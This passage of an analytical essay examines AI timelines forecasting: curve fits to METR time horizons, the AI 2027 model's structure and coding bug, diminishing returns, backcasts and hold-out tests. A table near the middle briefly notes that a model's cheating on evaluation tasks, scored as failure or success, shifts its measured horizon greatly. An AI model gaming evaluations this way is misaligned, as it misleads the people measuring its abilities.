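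The forecast date does depend on α, the percentage by which each doubling is shorter than the last, but the original model fixed α at 10%. At that value, the curve reaches 20,000 hours after 37 months. It takes 51 months if α is 5% and 28 months if α is 15%.

An equation that breaks down eventually can still be a good approximation for a few years, as titotal acknowledges, but there should be a good reason to choose it. The forecasters argued that longer tasks need progressively fewer new skills, so going from a one-week horizon to a one-year horizon might be about twice as easy as going from an hour to a week. That fits α = 0.1, because each of those steps is roughly six doublings and 0.9⁶ is about 0.53. But titotal doubts the premise for AI models because they learn from examples, and there are far more examples and tutorials for short tasks than for long ones. The forecasters also pointed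 out that horizons had grown faster since 2024. This is some evidence against a constant doubling time, but it doesn't favour this curve over the many others that accelerate.

They gave another reason to expect acceleration, which was that the delay between training a model and releasing it seemed to be shrinking. titotal replied that a shrinking delay makes progress look faster than it is, because the models come out closer together than they were developed. Lifland agreed to remove the argument.

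### Curves that agree about the past

To show how little the data constrain the forecast, titotal fitted two accelerating curves to METR's horizons. One was the superexponential, with α now estimated from the data at 8.4%, and the other was a curve titotal calls "quadexp", whose growth rate rises steadily but never becomes infinite. Each has three adjustable parameters, and the two look almost identical on a graph of the past. But by 2030 the superexponential gives an infinite horizon, while the quadexp gives one of a few months.

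titotal then drew six curves, each with a story to justify it, and noted when each would reach the two forecasters' thresholds for a superhuman coder:

| Curve | 1.5 months | 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Superexponential, each doubling 20% shorter | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's superexponential, with faster research from AI | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| Exponential at the 2024–2025 pace | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
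| Quadexp | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run exponential | 2031 | 2035 |
| Logistic, levelling off at 10 hours | Never | Never |

Some of these curves fit the whole record much worse than others, and titotal endorses none of them. Using the top two requires a reason to exclude the oldest models. They also put the 80% horizon at six weeks by mid-2026, but in March 2026 the best measured model reached little more than an hour. The other four remain possible, and their forecast dates range from 2027 to never.

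When titotal wrote, there were only 11 data points, so more data and better statistics might narrow the choice. Moss (2026) tested this in February in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, using data up to GPT-5.2, which was released in December 2025. His method comes from educational testing. Examiners can't compare students by raw scores if the students answered different questions, so they estimate each student's ability and each question's difficulty together. Moss did the same with AI models and METR's tasks. He modeled a task's difficulty as depending on its length plus a random amount, since tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty. He then tried four shapes for the growth of ability over time.

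All four fitted about equally well. The scores he used to compare them, which estimate how well each would predict new data, differed by at most about six points. The forecasts for the 50% horizon, with 95% intervals in brackets, differed much more:

| Trend | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | Sept 2028 (Mar 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – Oct 2033) |
| Power law | Jan 2028 (May 2027 – Jan 2029) | June 2030 (Dec 2028 – Jan 2033) |
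| Quadratic | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027 – Oct 2028) | Dec 2029 (July 2028 – Mar 2032) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

(The months here appear to be calendar months of about 730 hours rather than METR's working months of 167 hours. That makes the exponential's date about nine months later than it would be for a working month.)

The power law allowed growth either slower or faster than exponential, and the curve fitted to the data was faster. Moss concludes that the data do not support growth slower than exponential, at least within that family of curves. The data provide much less information about how strong any acceleration is. Moss also tried a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date, as AI 2027's does. The estimate of that date hardly moved from the range he had assumed before looking at the data, so the data contained almost no information about it.

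Thomas Kwa, who co-wrote METR's original paper, replied that METR also had measurements going back to GPT-2 in 2019, in an older dataset that Moss had not used. He guessed that an exponential or a slightly accelerating power law would fit the full period best. When Moss reran the analysis with all the models, the four scores were even closer, within about three points of each other. Kwa was right that the older models matter, but they matter because they put a visible kink in the record, which any single smooth curve has trouble fitting.

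That suggests a broken trend, with slow growth up to some date and faster growth afterwards. Korenblit, a data science student, fitted one in a reply to Moss and found the break in early 2024. When he combined the broken trend with a plain exponential, weighting them to give the best predictions, the broken trend got 64% of the weight. The two fitted almost equally well, though, and he calls the result "a lean, not a clear win".

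After a break in the trend, a forecaster could expect the new pace to hold until something else changes, or the old pace to return if the boost was temporary. The break alone isn't evidence for either forecast over one of smooth acceleration.

### Curves that level off

METR rejects a logistic trend, which looks exponential at first and then flattens, because it has seen no sign of growth slowing. In its online guide to the measurements, METR adds that fitting a logistic curve using only data from its early part is unreliable, since small differences in the data can produce very different ceilings.

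In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a logistic curve to the 15 models that had been the best of their time up to November 2025. A logistic curve has an inflection point, where growth stops speeding up and starts slowing down. Ge and colleagues estimated that this point came on 6 June 2025, whereas METR had placed it far in the future. Their curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

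That comparison favours the logistic curve, as they acknowledge. They fitted it by minimising errors in the horizon itself, while METR fitted its line by minimising errors in the logarithm of the horizon. When errors are measured in minutes, the few models with the longest horizons largely determine the result, and a curve can be wrong by a factor of ten about GPT-2 with almost no effect on its score. Both curves were also scored on the data used to fit them.

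The curve implies a ceiling on time horizons that can be checked against later models. A logistic curve reaches half its final height at its inflection point, which here is June 2025. GPT-5 came out two months later with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so the ceiling can't be much above four and a half hours. METR's larger task set gave GPT-5 a horizon about 55% longer, which would raise the ceiling to roughly seven hours. Eleven days after the date on the paper, METR added Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours. The interval for that measurement starts at 5.3 hours, so it doesn't rule out a seven-hour ceiling by itself, but the horizon of a working week that Faisal relays for the best recent models would be far above it.

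Their more interesting proposal treats AI progress as the product of two technologies that each level off: the base language model, and training models to reason step by step before they answer. They estimate an inflection point of November 2024 for the first and June 2026 for the second. They prove that when several such curves follow one another and their effects multiply, total growth can look roughly exponential until the last curve flattens. On this account, METR's straight line comes from a series of breakthroughs that happened to arrive in time, and it will continue only if another one does. They say that judging whether one will arrive requires knowledge of the field and can't be done by fitting curves.

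The two-technology model matches METR's long-run exponential until about July 2026, then flattens. An exponential that starts at one hour in March 2025 and doubles every seven months would reach about five hours by then. Opus 4.6 passed that level five months early, so the data moved above both curves before they separated. This counts against the dates Ge and colleagues estimated, but not against the idea of successive technologies, since a third technology may have arrived or the second may have more room to improve than they thought. They present the model as a plausible alternative, not a rigorous forecast.

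### Whether horizons must eventually become infinite

Some forecasters prefer an accelerating trend for a reason other than its fit to the data. The AI Futures Project argues that AI systems will eventually outperform people on tasks of every length. The horizon of such a system would be infinite, because there would be no limit on the length of task it could do. An exponential never reaches infinity, so at some point the trend has to rise faster than an exponential.

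Kwa calls this a good argument in his note for METR. The AI 2027 forecasters were more hesitant about it because METR defines the time horizon by how often a model succeeds, not by whether it succeeds more often than people do. People also fail more often on longer tasks. An AI system that beats human experts at every task length will still have a finite horizon if it fails more often as tasks get longer. METR's formula guarantees this, because any positive β eventually brings the success rate p below one half.

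The argument works better if the horizon is redefined as the longest task on which an AI system does at least as well as a person, but METR doesn't publish a trend for that quantity. Even with this definition, the argument shows only that growth must accelerate at some point before AI outperforms people at everything. It doesn't establish when the acceleration happens or what value α should take. The forecasters admitted that it was unclear how well the argument applies to the range of horizons they were forecasting.

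Most of the disagreement about dates comes from the value of α. Kwa points out that in the AI Futures Project's later model, changing only the parameter that controls how much easier or harder each doubling gets can move the forecast date of the first automated coder from 2028 to 2050. There is very little data to estimate that parameter.

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the project's forecasters, tested the effect of the curve's shape in December 2025 by replacing the superexponential in the new model with a plain exponential and leaving his other parameters alone. This moved the forecast date for the automated coder five years later, to 2034. He then shortened the doubling time to about four months, which is closer to the recent pace, and the date moved back to 2030, one year later than with the superexponential.

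He has doubts about the test himself. The horizon an automated coder needs is a guess, and he thinks that guess might have to change along with the curve. If long tasks do get progressively easier for AI, a horizon of many years means less than it would on an exponential.

Kokotajlo still prefers the superexponential curve on theoretical grounds, but he leans against treating the recent speed-up as evidence for it. Progress also sped up on other benchmarks, where nobody expects superexponential growth. He thinks the speed-up more likely happened because companies began spending much more on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. They can't keep increasing that spending at the same rate once it makes up most of the cost of training, so he expected growth to fall back towards its long-run average.

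### What each choice is worth in time

At a doubling time of four months, a 1.5-fold difference in a measured horizon is 0.58 of a doubling, or a little over two months. The same conversion applies to the other measurement choices:

| Choice | Difference in the 50% horizon | Shift in the date |
|---|---|---|
| Removing METR's regularisation penalty | Up to 20% | About 1 month |
| Shape of the success curve (Opus 4.6) | 1.5-fold | About 2 months |
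| Private tasks only (Opus 4.6) | 40% | About 3 months |
| Resampling the tasks | Often twofold either way | 4 months either way |
| Cheating as failure or success (GPT-5.6 Sol) | At least 24-fold | At least 18 months |

The treatment of cheating is the exception. It would matter less to a forecaster who fits a line through many models than to one who starts from GPT-5.6 Sol alone. But if cheating stays this common, it will affect every new measurement.

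Even large disagreements about measurement can have modest effects on the date. Moss argued that METR's 80% horizons are roughly ten times too long, because the hardest tasks of a given length lower the average success rate more than the easiest ones raise it. Kwa replied that METR's method already nearly captures this effect, and Barry's Bayesian model gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. But even if Moss is right, the 80% horizon reaches 125 years only 20 months later on his exponential trend and 10 months later on his quadratic one. Shortening every model's horizon by the same factor lowers the whole trend without changing its slope, and the delay is smaller on an accelerating curve because its doublings are quicker.

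The shape of the trend has a larger effect, which grows with the length of the horizon being forecast. In AI 2027's version, switching from an exponential to a superexponential moves the forecast date for a horizon of one working month 14 months earlier, and the date for ten working years three years earlier. In Moss's analysis, the exponential and quadratic forecasts are 10 months apart for a horizon of one month and 31 months apart for a horizon of 125 years.

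The curve's shape therefore matters much less to a forecaster with a nearby threshold. Starting from a 12-hour horizon and a four-month doubling time, exponential growth reaches a horizon of one working month in 15 months. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, that falls to 13 months. Reaching ten working years takes 43 months with exponential growth and 27 months with the shrinking doubling times. Forecasters can mostly ignore the argument over superexponential growth if they think an AI system with a one-month horizon could automate coding, but not if they think it would take a ten-year horizon.

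Published intervals usually leave out uncertainty about the shape of the curve. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, fits straight lines to the logarithms of METR's time horizons and extends them to a working month and a working year. It resamples the AI models 10,000 times to get a range of dates, but fits a straight line each time. The paper states that the dates hold only if the fitted trend continues.

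Waiting for more measurements may not settle which shape is right, because METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Opus 4.6, at 12 hours, was less than half a doubling below that limit. Longer tasks are also much more expensive to build and to time people on. Kokotajlo worries that by 2027 METR will have more or less given up on measuring horizons, just when forecasters would need the figures to tell steady exponential growth from the start of something faster. He would rather extrapolate regular studies of how much AI speeds up programmers, but those studies don't go back far enough to show a trend.

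## How the causes a model includes or omits change the date

A forecaster can extend METR's trend line without deciding what causes AI progress. The AI 2027 forecasters tried to model some of the causes in April 2025, and their group published a rebuilt model that December. With median parameters, the rebuilt model's date was five years later than the original's. The group's breakdown of the difference shows how much a date can depend on what a model includes.

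### The AI 2027 model

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) predicts when an AI company will develop a superhuman coder. To reach this milestone, the company must be able to use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, each doing coding tasks 30 times as fast as its best engineer.

Their simpler model starts with the time horizon curves from the last section and makes three adjustments. It adds about four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough. It takes off about one month because companies may have better internal models than the public ones METR had tested. Then it speeds up the projected progress to account for AI systems that help with AI research.

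To calculate the speed-up, the forecasters measured the remaining distance to the milestone in months of progress at the 2024 pace. They attributed about half of that progress to better algorithms and half to more computing power, and applied a multiplier only to the algorithmic half. The multiplier started at about 1.1 and rose as AI systems got closer to the milestone. A multiplier of 3 would double the overall pace, because computing power would stay at 1 and the average of 3 and 1 is 2.

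AI assistance nearly halves the wait with either curve. With Lifland's central values and the superexponential curve, the horizon would reach ten working years after 37 months without assistance, and the first two adjustments bring the total to about 40. Assistance cuts this to 22 months from the starting point in March 2025, which gives January 2027. With the exponential curve, assistance shortens the wait from about 76 months to 42, which gives September 2028.

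The "exponential" option was therefore exponential only before the speed-up. This was easy to miss in *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders* as first published, and the forecasters added a clarification in December 2025.

Lifland and Jurkovic also built a more complex model, which starts from the date when AI systems match the best people on RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research engineering tasks. It then adds time for each gap between those tasks and real work, such as handling large codebases or working without ready-made tests. Lifland added 5.5 months for difficulties that nobody had listed, in an attempt to quantify structural uncertainty. This allowance can only make the date later, because the model doesn't allow negative gaps.

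Lifland's median was 2027 with the simpler model and 2028 with the complex one, and Jurkovic's was 2027 with both. Forecasters at the company FutureSearch put their own parameters into the complex model and got 2032. In these results, the parameters seemed to matter more than the structure. But both models used the same calculation for AI assistance, so comparing them could not reveal a mistake in it.

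In May 2025 Lifland revised both models in response to feedback, and his medians moved to 2029 and 2030.

### Where the five years came from

In the December model, the AI Futures Project began modelling the causes of progress instead of treating it as something that happens with time. The central quantity is effective compute, the computing power used for training multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Programmers, AI systems and computing power for experiments all contribute to research, which makes the software more efficient. As effective compute grows, time horizons lengthen and more capable AI systems take over more of the coding, which speeds up research again.

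With Lifland's median parameters, this model puts the superhuman coder in December 2031. The group compares that with January 2027 rather than September 2028, so that both runs use a superexponential curve. It published the size of each delay but didn't sort the changes by type, as the last column here does:

| Change | Delay | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Updated parameter estimates | About 1 year | Parameter |
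| Smaller effect of research automation | About 2 years | Structure and a coding error |
| Slower growth of compute and labour | About 1 year | Parameter, arguably structure |
| Compute for experiments | About 1 year | Structure |

The clearest effect of new data is in the parameter updates. About 0.6 years of the delay came from 80% time horizons growing more slowly than the earlier median parameters implied. Even this effect depended on the choice to model the 80% horizon rather than the 50% horizon, on which Claude Opus 4.5 had done well.

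Adding compute for experiments changes the model's structure. In the earlier model, labour was the only input to better software, so faster coding directly sped up research. In practice, researchers also wait for experiments to run. If, for example, experiments took half of a project's time, AI that made coding instantaneous would only double the pace of research.

It is harder to say whether the slower growth of compute and labour is a parameter update or an added cause. The group now projects smaller increases in the leading company's computing power and staff, and says its earlier model also took changes in both into account, though more crudely. That sounds like a parameter update. But the parameter table that Lifland and Jurkovic published in April has no row for either, so anyone working from it would have had to add a cause.

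Two years of the change in the forecast date come from how the models treat research automation. The newer model includes diminishing returns to research, which the earlier model left out. It also has a much smaller research speedup from AI systems short of a superhuman coder, and about half of that reduction came from a bug.

The forecasters had meant to interpolate the part of the multiplier above 1, but their code interpolated the whole multiplier. In their example, the multiplier starts at 1.1 and reaches 8.5 when the superhuman coder arrives. Halfway there, it should have been:

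1 + 0.1 × √(7.5 ÷ 0.1) = 1.87

The code instead gave:

1.1 × √(8.5 ÷ 1.1) = 3.06

Lifland and Jurkovic estimate that the model's median changed by about nine months because the code ran a different equation from the one they had chosen. The mistake was in the code, not in a parameter or the theory of progress. Monte Carlo simulation couldn't expose it because every run contained it.

The other half of the difference was structural. It came from their earlier interpolation method, which gave higher estimates of early speed-ups than the new model does.

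### Why diminishing returns matter

Let A be the efficiency of the software and R the amount of research done per year. A simple equation for progress is:

growth rate of A = k × R ÷ A^φ

Here k is a constant, and φ (phi) sets how quickly further gains get harder. If φ is zero, the growth rate depends only on R, so doubling research permanently doubles the rate of progress, as the AI 2027 timelines model implied. If φ is 1, each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much research as the one before.

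In an example with invented numbers, efficiency has been doubling every year and a milestone is ten doublings away, so on the current trend it will arrive in ten years. If AI assistance doubles the amount of research, once and permanently, and there are no diminishing returns, efficiency doubles every six months and the milestone arrives in five years.

With φ equal to 1, the steady trend must have come from growing research effort. Efficiency could only keep doubling every year because research was doubling every year too. If that growth continues and AI assistance doubles research on top of it, progress looks like this:

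| Years from now | Doublings on the old trend | With AI, no diminishing returns | With AI, φ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 6.0 |
| 9 | 9 | 18 | 10.0 |

The milestone now arrives after nine years instead of five. Progress is faster at first, but the easier gains run out sooner, and by the fifth year the pace is almost back to one doubling a year. The extra research has added one doubling in total. Progress would stay faster than the old trend only if AI assistance kept increasing.

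The forecaster could not have spotted the problem from past efficiency data alone, because both versions of the equation fit a steady doubling every year. They explain the doubling differently, so they make different predictions when the amount of research changes.

The corrected model has a new parameter to estimate, φ, and its size affects the date. If φ is 0.5, each doubling takes about 41% more research than the last, and the milestone arrives after about eight years. The earlier forecasters had in effect set φ to zero, which could be called a parameter error. But the group says it had not realised it was making this assumption, so it could not have put a range on φ.

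The same team had included diminishing returns in its separate AI 2027 forecast of what would happen after a superhuman coder arrived, so their omission from its forecast of the years before is surprising.

### How much of the shift was structural

If the bug accounts for nine months of the five years and the parameter updates for a year, structural changes account for about three and a quarter years, or two and a quarter if slower growth of compute and labour counts as a parameter update. These figures are rough because the group rounded its estimates and because the changes interact. A smaller speed-up from AI makes less difference once the model includes diminishing returns, so the split depends on the order in which the changes are made.

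The group says that improvements to its modelling changed its views more than new evidence did. Kokotajlo likewise thought that, for the period after coding is automated, disputes about how to build the model mattered more than evidence about its parameters.

The forecasters' own medians moved less than the model's date. Before the rebuild, Kokotajlo's median for a superhuman coder was 2028 and Lifland's was 2030. Afterwards, their medians for the somewhat easier automated coder were late 2029 and 2032. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that some newspapers compared the old forecast's most likely date with the new model's median-parameter date. That exaggerates the change, because the most likely date comes well before the median when a forecast has a long tail of late dates.

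The team also came to rely on its model more. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland says that the original timelines forecast mostly explained the team's reasoning and that the AI 2027 story was not generated from it. By December 2025, Kokotajlo was mostly going with the new model over his own intuition that the automated coder was less than five years away. A structural error in the new model would therefore affect his own forecast more directly.

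### Whether adding causes makes a better model

In 2025 titotal criticised the AI 2027 model as too complicated for the evidence behind it. By titotal's count, one of its curves needed nine parameters once everything was included, while METR had 11 data points. The model still left out regulation, the supply of training data and total investment, among other things. Each cause the forecasters included needed a value and an assumption about how it interacts with the rest. titotal argued that forecasters have to justify the complications they add, since otherwise the model can easily overfit the data or produce the answer they already wanted.

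In the RE-Bench part of the complex model, Lifland and Jurkovic fitted a curve to past scores, which suggested that AI systems would match the best people in 2026. But instead of the curve, their simulation used date ranges that the forecasters had chosen by judgment. Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031.

Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo. They paid titotal a $500 bounty for finding mistakes, and Lifland agreed that RE-Bench perhaps didn't belong in the model and that the number of free parameters was a reason to distrust the forecast. But he thought it important to make a best guess about every relevant cause, even where there was little data. He considered theirs the least bad timelines model available, and thought publishing it helped others see where the dates came from and criticise them. He first wrote that the critique was not strong enough to move the team's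 median significantly, then edited his reply to say it might be.

The December model partly supports both sides. titotal had complained that the equation for the AI speed-up had little justification. Lifland replied that the speed-up seemed reasonable, and that he had not had time to look closely at that part of the critique. The modeling of the speed-up later accounted for two of the five years.

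A much simpler forecast would have come within five months of the rebuilt model's date. With Lifland's original parameters, an exponential curve and no speed-up, the 76 months of progress end in July 2031, slightly earlier than in the rebuilt model. The match is partly luck, since the new model uses a superexponential curve and different parameters. But it shows that adding one cause can make a forecast worse if the causes that offset it are missing. The AI 2027 forecasters had included the speed-up from AI assistance but not the diminishing returns and limits on experiments that hold research back.

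The simple version isn't safer in general, though. Leaving out AI assistance amounts to assuming that it will never have any effect, which is hard to defend when AI systems already write code at AI companies. The team fixed its model by adding more causes, which meant guessing more numbers, and it acknowledges that only some of the new model's parameter values come from data.

### New data in April 2026

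The next change came mainly from new evidence. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The team kept the structure of its forecasting model but switched to METR's newer set of tasks and added three recent AI models, including Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5.

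Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thinks an automated coder needs from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The change reflected his judgment about what time horizons mean, not a new measurement. It removes about 1.6 doublings, which shortens the forecast by about six months if the doubling time stays at four months, and by less on a superexponential curve.

In three months, changes to parameters moved the forecasts about a year and a half earlier, more than the year that parameter updates had added in December.

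### Three anchors in August 2026

To give a date, the model needs an estimate of how much effective compute an automated coder requires. Until August 2026, the team based this estimate on time horizons alone. The estimate therefore depended on the strength of any superexponential growth and on the horizon required, both of which are largely guesses.

The AI Futures Project therefore added two other anchors, meaning measured quantities that it can extrapolate to the automated coder. It gives most weight to coding uplift, which is how many times faster software engineers at AI companies work because of AI. An uplift of 1 means no speed-up, so the team extrapolates uplift minus 1. In the simplest version, this grows exponentially:

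time remaining = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) ÷ (current uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo's central estimates are a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a required uplift of 20. These imply 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The table starts from mid-August 2026 and changes one estimate at a time:

| Current uplift | Doubling time | Uplift needed | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|---|
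| 2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2028 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | September 2028 |
| 2 | 3.6 months | 20 | November 2027 |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | September 2027 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 20 | April 2030 |

The required uplift matters little here. Raising it from 20 to 32, the central figure in the full model, delays the date by only four months. The current uplift matters more, and it is poorly known. A METR study found values between 1.04 and 1.2, but METR thinks these were too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. An internal survey at Anthropic in April 2026 gave an average of 4, though staff may well overestimate how much AI helps them.

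The growth rate has similar problems. The figure in Anthropic's surveys rose from 1.25 to 4 in about seven months, which would mean a doubling time of two months. The group lengthens this to about 3.5 months because the newer survey concerned Claude Mythos Preview, which was ahead of Anthropic's usual trend. The surveys are also hard to compare because the first figure is a median among heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool and the second is a geometric mean. Kokotajlo chose five months partly out of deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower.

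The third anchor is the annual revenue of the leading AI developer. The team relates revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index. The team then guesses how much revenue the leading company would have when it first got an automated coder. Because the model ties revenue to capabilities instead of dates, a slowdown in building data centres also slows revenue growth. But the model leaves out two other things that affect revenue: profit margins and how much computing power companies use to serve customers.

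All three anchors gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. He had chosen the parameters before seeing the results. Lifland had looked at the simple uplift model's output before setting his uplift parameters, and the group admits that its members may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views.

The three forecasts also share most of a model, including the projections of compute and labour and the feedback from AI to research, so their agreement is no evidence that those parts are correct. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster on the update, noted that the compute and labour projections had not changed since December, although he now expected more spending on AI infrastructure. These projections accounted for one of the five years in the earlier breakdown.

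The August update contained other structural changes. The team had been calibrating the model as if human researchers alone produced current progress, which underestimates how much effective compute had to grow to produce recent gains in time horizons. The simulation then added AI assistance, so it reached the automated coder too soon. The team corrected this and also added the time needed to train a new model before a software improvement can take effect. This delay mainly slows progress after coding is automated. The team says it had overlooked the delay until recently and may have overlooked other factors.

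The forecasts also now predict something slightly different. They assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so a slowdown imposed by a government would not count as evidence against them.

Despite these changes, the forecast dates became only slightly earlier. Changing a model's structure doesn't always move the forecast much, especially when some changes make the date earlier and others make it later.

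The release of a new AI system doesn't necessarily change the forecast date either. When a reader of the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) asked whether OpenAI's Astra had influenced the forecast, the answer was no, because the forecasting model already allows for more powerful systems arriving every few months. The AI Futures Project had published no later timelines update by late November 2026.

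Another reader pointed out that the gap between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts had not narrowed. Lifland agreed that it had stayed about the same and called this somewhat concerning. In April their medians for the automated coder were two years apart, even though both used the same model. The difference comes from their parameters and the adjustments each makes to the results, and rebuilding the model's structure has done little to reduce it.

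## Testing a model's structure against the past

The AI Futures Project found most of the structural errors in its first timelines model by building a second one. Forecasters can look for such errors with less work by checking a model against past data, because an equation for the next five years of AI progress usually also implies something about the last five.

### Running a model backwards

A backcast runs a model backwards from its starting date to see whether it reproduces the known past. titotal did this with AI 2027's equation for how much AI systems speed up research. The forecasters' code calculated the multiplier on algorithmic progress as:

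V = m₀ × (m₁ ÷ m₀)^(p/P)

Here m₀ is the multiplier at the start of the forecast, about 1.1, and m₁ is its value when a superhuman coder arrives. P is the total progress needed to get there, and p is the progress made since the forecast began. For earlier years p is negative, so the equation gives a multiplier for those years too. titotal argues that this is a fair use of the equation because nothing about 2025 is special, so someone who had started the same simulation in 2022 should have got the same relative speeds.

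When the model is run back to 2022, its speed-up factor falls to about 0.6. The rise from there to 1.1 means AI progress became about 80% faster in three years (titotal's figure is 66%, which fits a rise from 0.6 to 1). Yet Nikola Jurkovic, one of the two main forecasters, had estimated that AI tools made algorithmic progress only 3–30% faster.

The mismatch is probably worse than that. titotal's graph shows the overall pace of progress, which averages the algorithmic multiplier with a fixed value of 1 for computing power. An overall pace of 0.6 therefore implies an algorithmic multiplier of about 0.2. If 1 means no help from AI, the AI tools of 2022 would have had to make research five times slower.

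The forecasters had set the starting value at 1.1 to match Jurkovic's estimate, and assumed that this was enough. But the equation allows the multiplier to fall below 1. titotal calculated that for the multiplier to be 1 in 2022 and 1.1 in 2025, the equation would need a final multiplier of 1.17, so a superhuman coder would hardly speed up research.

This is the coding error from the last section, seen from the other side. The equation that the forecasters had intended was:

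V = 1 + (m₀ − 1) × ((m₁ − 1) ÷ (m₀ − 1))^(p/P)

The second term shrinks towards zero as the model goes back in time, and the multiplier approaches 1. With the forecasters' example values of 1.1 and 8.5, the multiplier for 2022 is almost exactly 1, so progress in early 2025 is about 10% faster than in 2022, well inside Jurkovic's range. Running the model backwards in time once was enough to reveal the error.

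The intended equation passes the backcast, even though it still leaves out diminishing returns and the limits on experiments. A backcast can't detect these omissions, because AI helped researchers so little before 2025 that the equation's treatment of that help hardly affects the result.

titotal also ran the complete model back over METR's time horizons. With Jurkovic's median parameters, the superexponential curve did not match the record at all once the speed-up was included, and the "exponential" one matched it loosely. This is weaker evidence against the model. A forecaster who believes that progress changed pace in 2024 does not expect her curve to fit 2019, and a backcast counts against her only for the years that she claims the equation describes. But she then has to explain why the older years don't count, which is an argument about reference classes.

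### Predicting a year that has already happened

In a hold-out test, the forecaster fits a model to part of the data and checks its predictions on the rest. METR cross-validated its success curves this way, but it held out tasks, so the test did not check predictions about the future. To test a timelines model, the held-out data must come later than the data used to fit it. *The Validation Crisis* (Saks, 2026), a self-published book by a builder of trading systems, recommends a routine from finance called walk-forward validation. The analyst uses only information available at the date of the forecast, then scores the forecast only on what happened afterwards. Several well-known AI forecasts are now old enough to test this way.

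METR's trend line is the easiest to test. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, had a 50% horizon of 60 minutes on METR's newer set of tasks. METR's long-run doubling time was seven months. The first two rows below carry that forward, once as an exponential and once with each doubling 10% shorter than the last. The other two rows use the same shapes but choose the initial doubling time so that the curve passes through Claude Opus 4.6, a year later:

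| Curve | Initial doubling time | August 2025 | February 2026 | February 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 7 months | 1.8 hours | 3.3 hours | 11 hours |
| 10% shorter doublings | 7 months | 1.8 hours | 3.4 hours | 16 hours |
| Exponential | 3.3 months | 3.5 hours | 12 hours | 144 hours |
| 10% shorter doublings | 3.8 months | 3.1 hours | 12 hours | 680 hours |
| Measured | | 3.6 hours (GPT-5) | 12 hours (Opus 4.6) | |

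With a seven-month doubling time, both curve shapes underpredict Opus 4.6's time horizon by a factor of about 3.5. Changing the shape moves the prediction by only ten minutes, while changing the rate removes the error entirely. A better rate was available at the time. The AI 2027 forecasters noted that METR's original report gave a doubling time of 3.5 months for 2024–2025, which predicts almost 11 hours. METR had few data points for those years and used the whole record. The error was therefore in a parameter, the doubling time, and came from the choice of which past years were used to estimate it.

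The test provides almost no evidence about the shape of the curve. GPT-5 came out halfway through the year, and METR estimated its time horizon at between 2 and 8 hours, which fits both of the faster curves. Those curves differ nearly fivefold by February 2027, but by then both are far above the 16 hours at which METR's measurements become unreliable.

Even the conclusion about the rate is less certain than the table suggests. The 95% interval for Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran from 32 to 106 minutes. Starting from 106 minutes, the seven-month exponential predicts 5.8 hours, just inside the interval for Opus 4.6. The size of the miss also depends on which model the test ends with. Claude Opus 4.5, released three months earlier, had a horizon a little over twice the original prediction for its date. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues more generally that the trend is visible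 over several years, but METR's intervals are too wide to show it over short spans. The intervals overlap substantially even for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out 15 months apart and clearly differed in ability.

The faster rate is believable because it doesn't depend on one model. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) estimates that horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after the original paper, before Opus 4.6 existed. That is a doubling every three and a half months.

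The two figures in the test are also not quite comparable, because the 12-hour figure includes METR's March 2026 correction and the 60-minute figure predates it. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the correction affected earlier models less. Without it, Opus 4.6's time horizon would be up to 15 hours, so the correction makes the miss look smaller.

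### Putting the true inputs into an old forecast

After a forecast turns out wrong, an analyst can rerun its equations with the actual values of the inputs. If the error disappears, the inputs caused it; otherwise, something is wrong with the equations.

The best-known case is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors. Cotra asked how much computing power training a transformative AI system would take and when someone could afford it. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* describes the core of the report as a probability distribution over the computing power needed with 2020 algorithms, including some chance that no amount would be enough. In the model, better algorithms lower the requirement each year, while cheaper chips and larger budgets increase the computing power developers can afford.

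The distribution came from six comparisons with biology, which Saks lists and which are the anchors of the title. Two were the computation a human brain performs in a lifetime and the computation performed over all of evolution, and a third used the size of the genome. The other three assumed a neural network on the scale of the brain, trained on tasks with short, medium or long horizons. The anchors spanned 17 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and Cotra weighted them by judgment, which gave a median of about 2050. In 2022 she moved the median to about 2040, after raising her estimate of available hardware, shifting weight towards the shorter horizons and redefining the target. Saks objects that Cotra had set no rule in advance for such changes, and that the revision therefore can't count as a test of the method.

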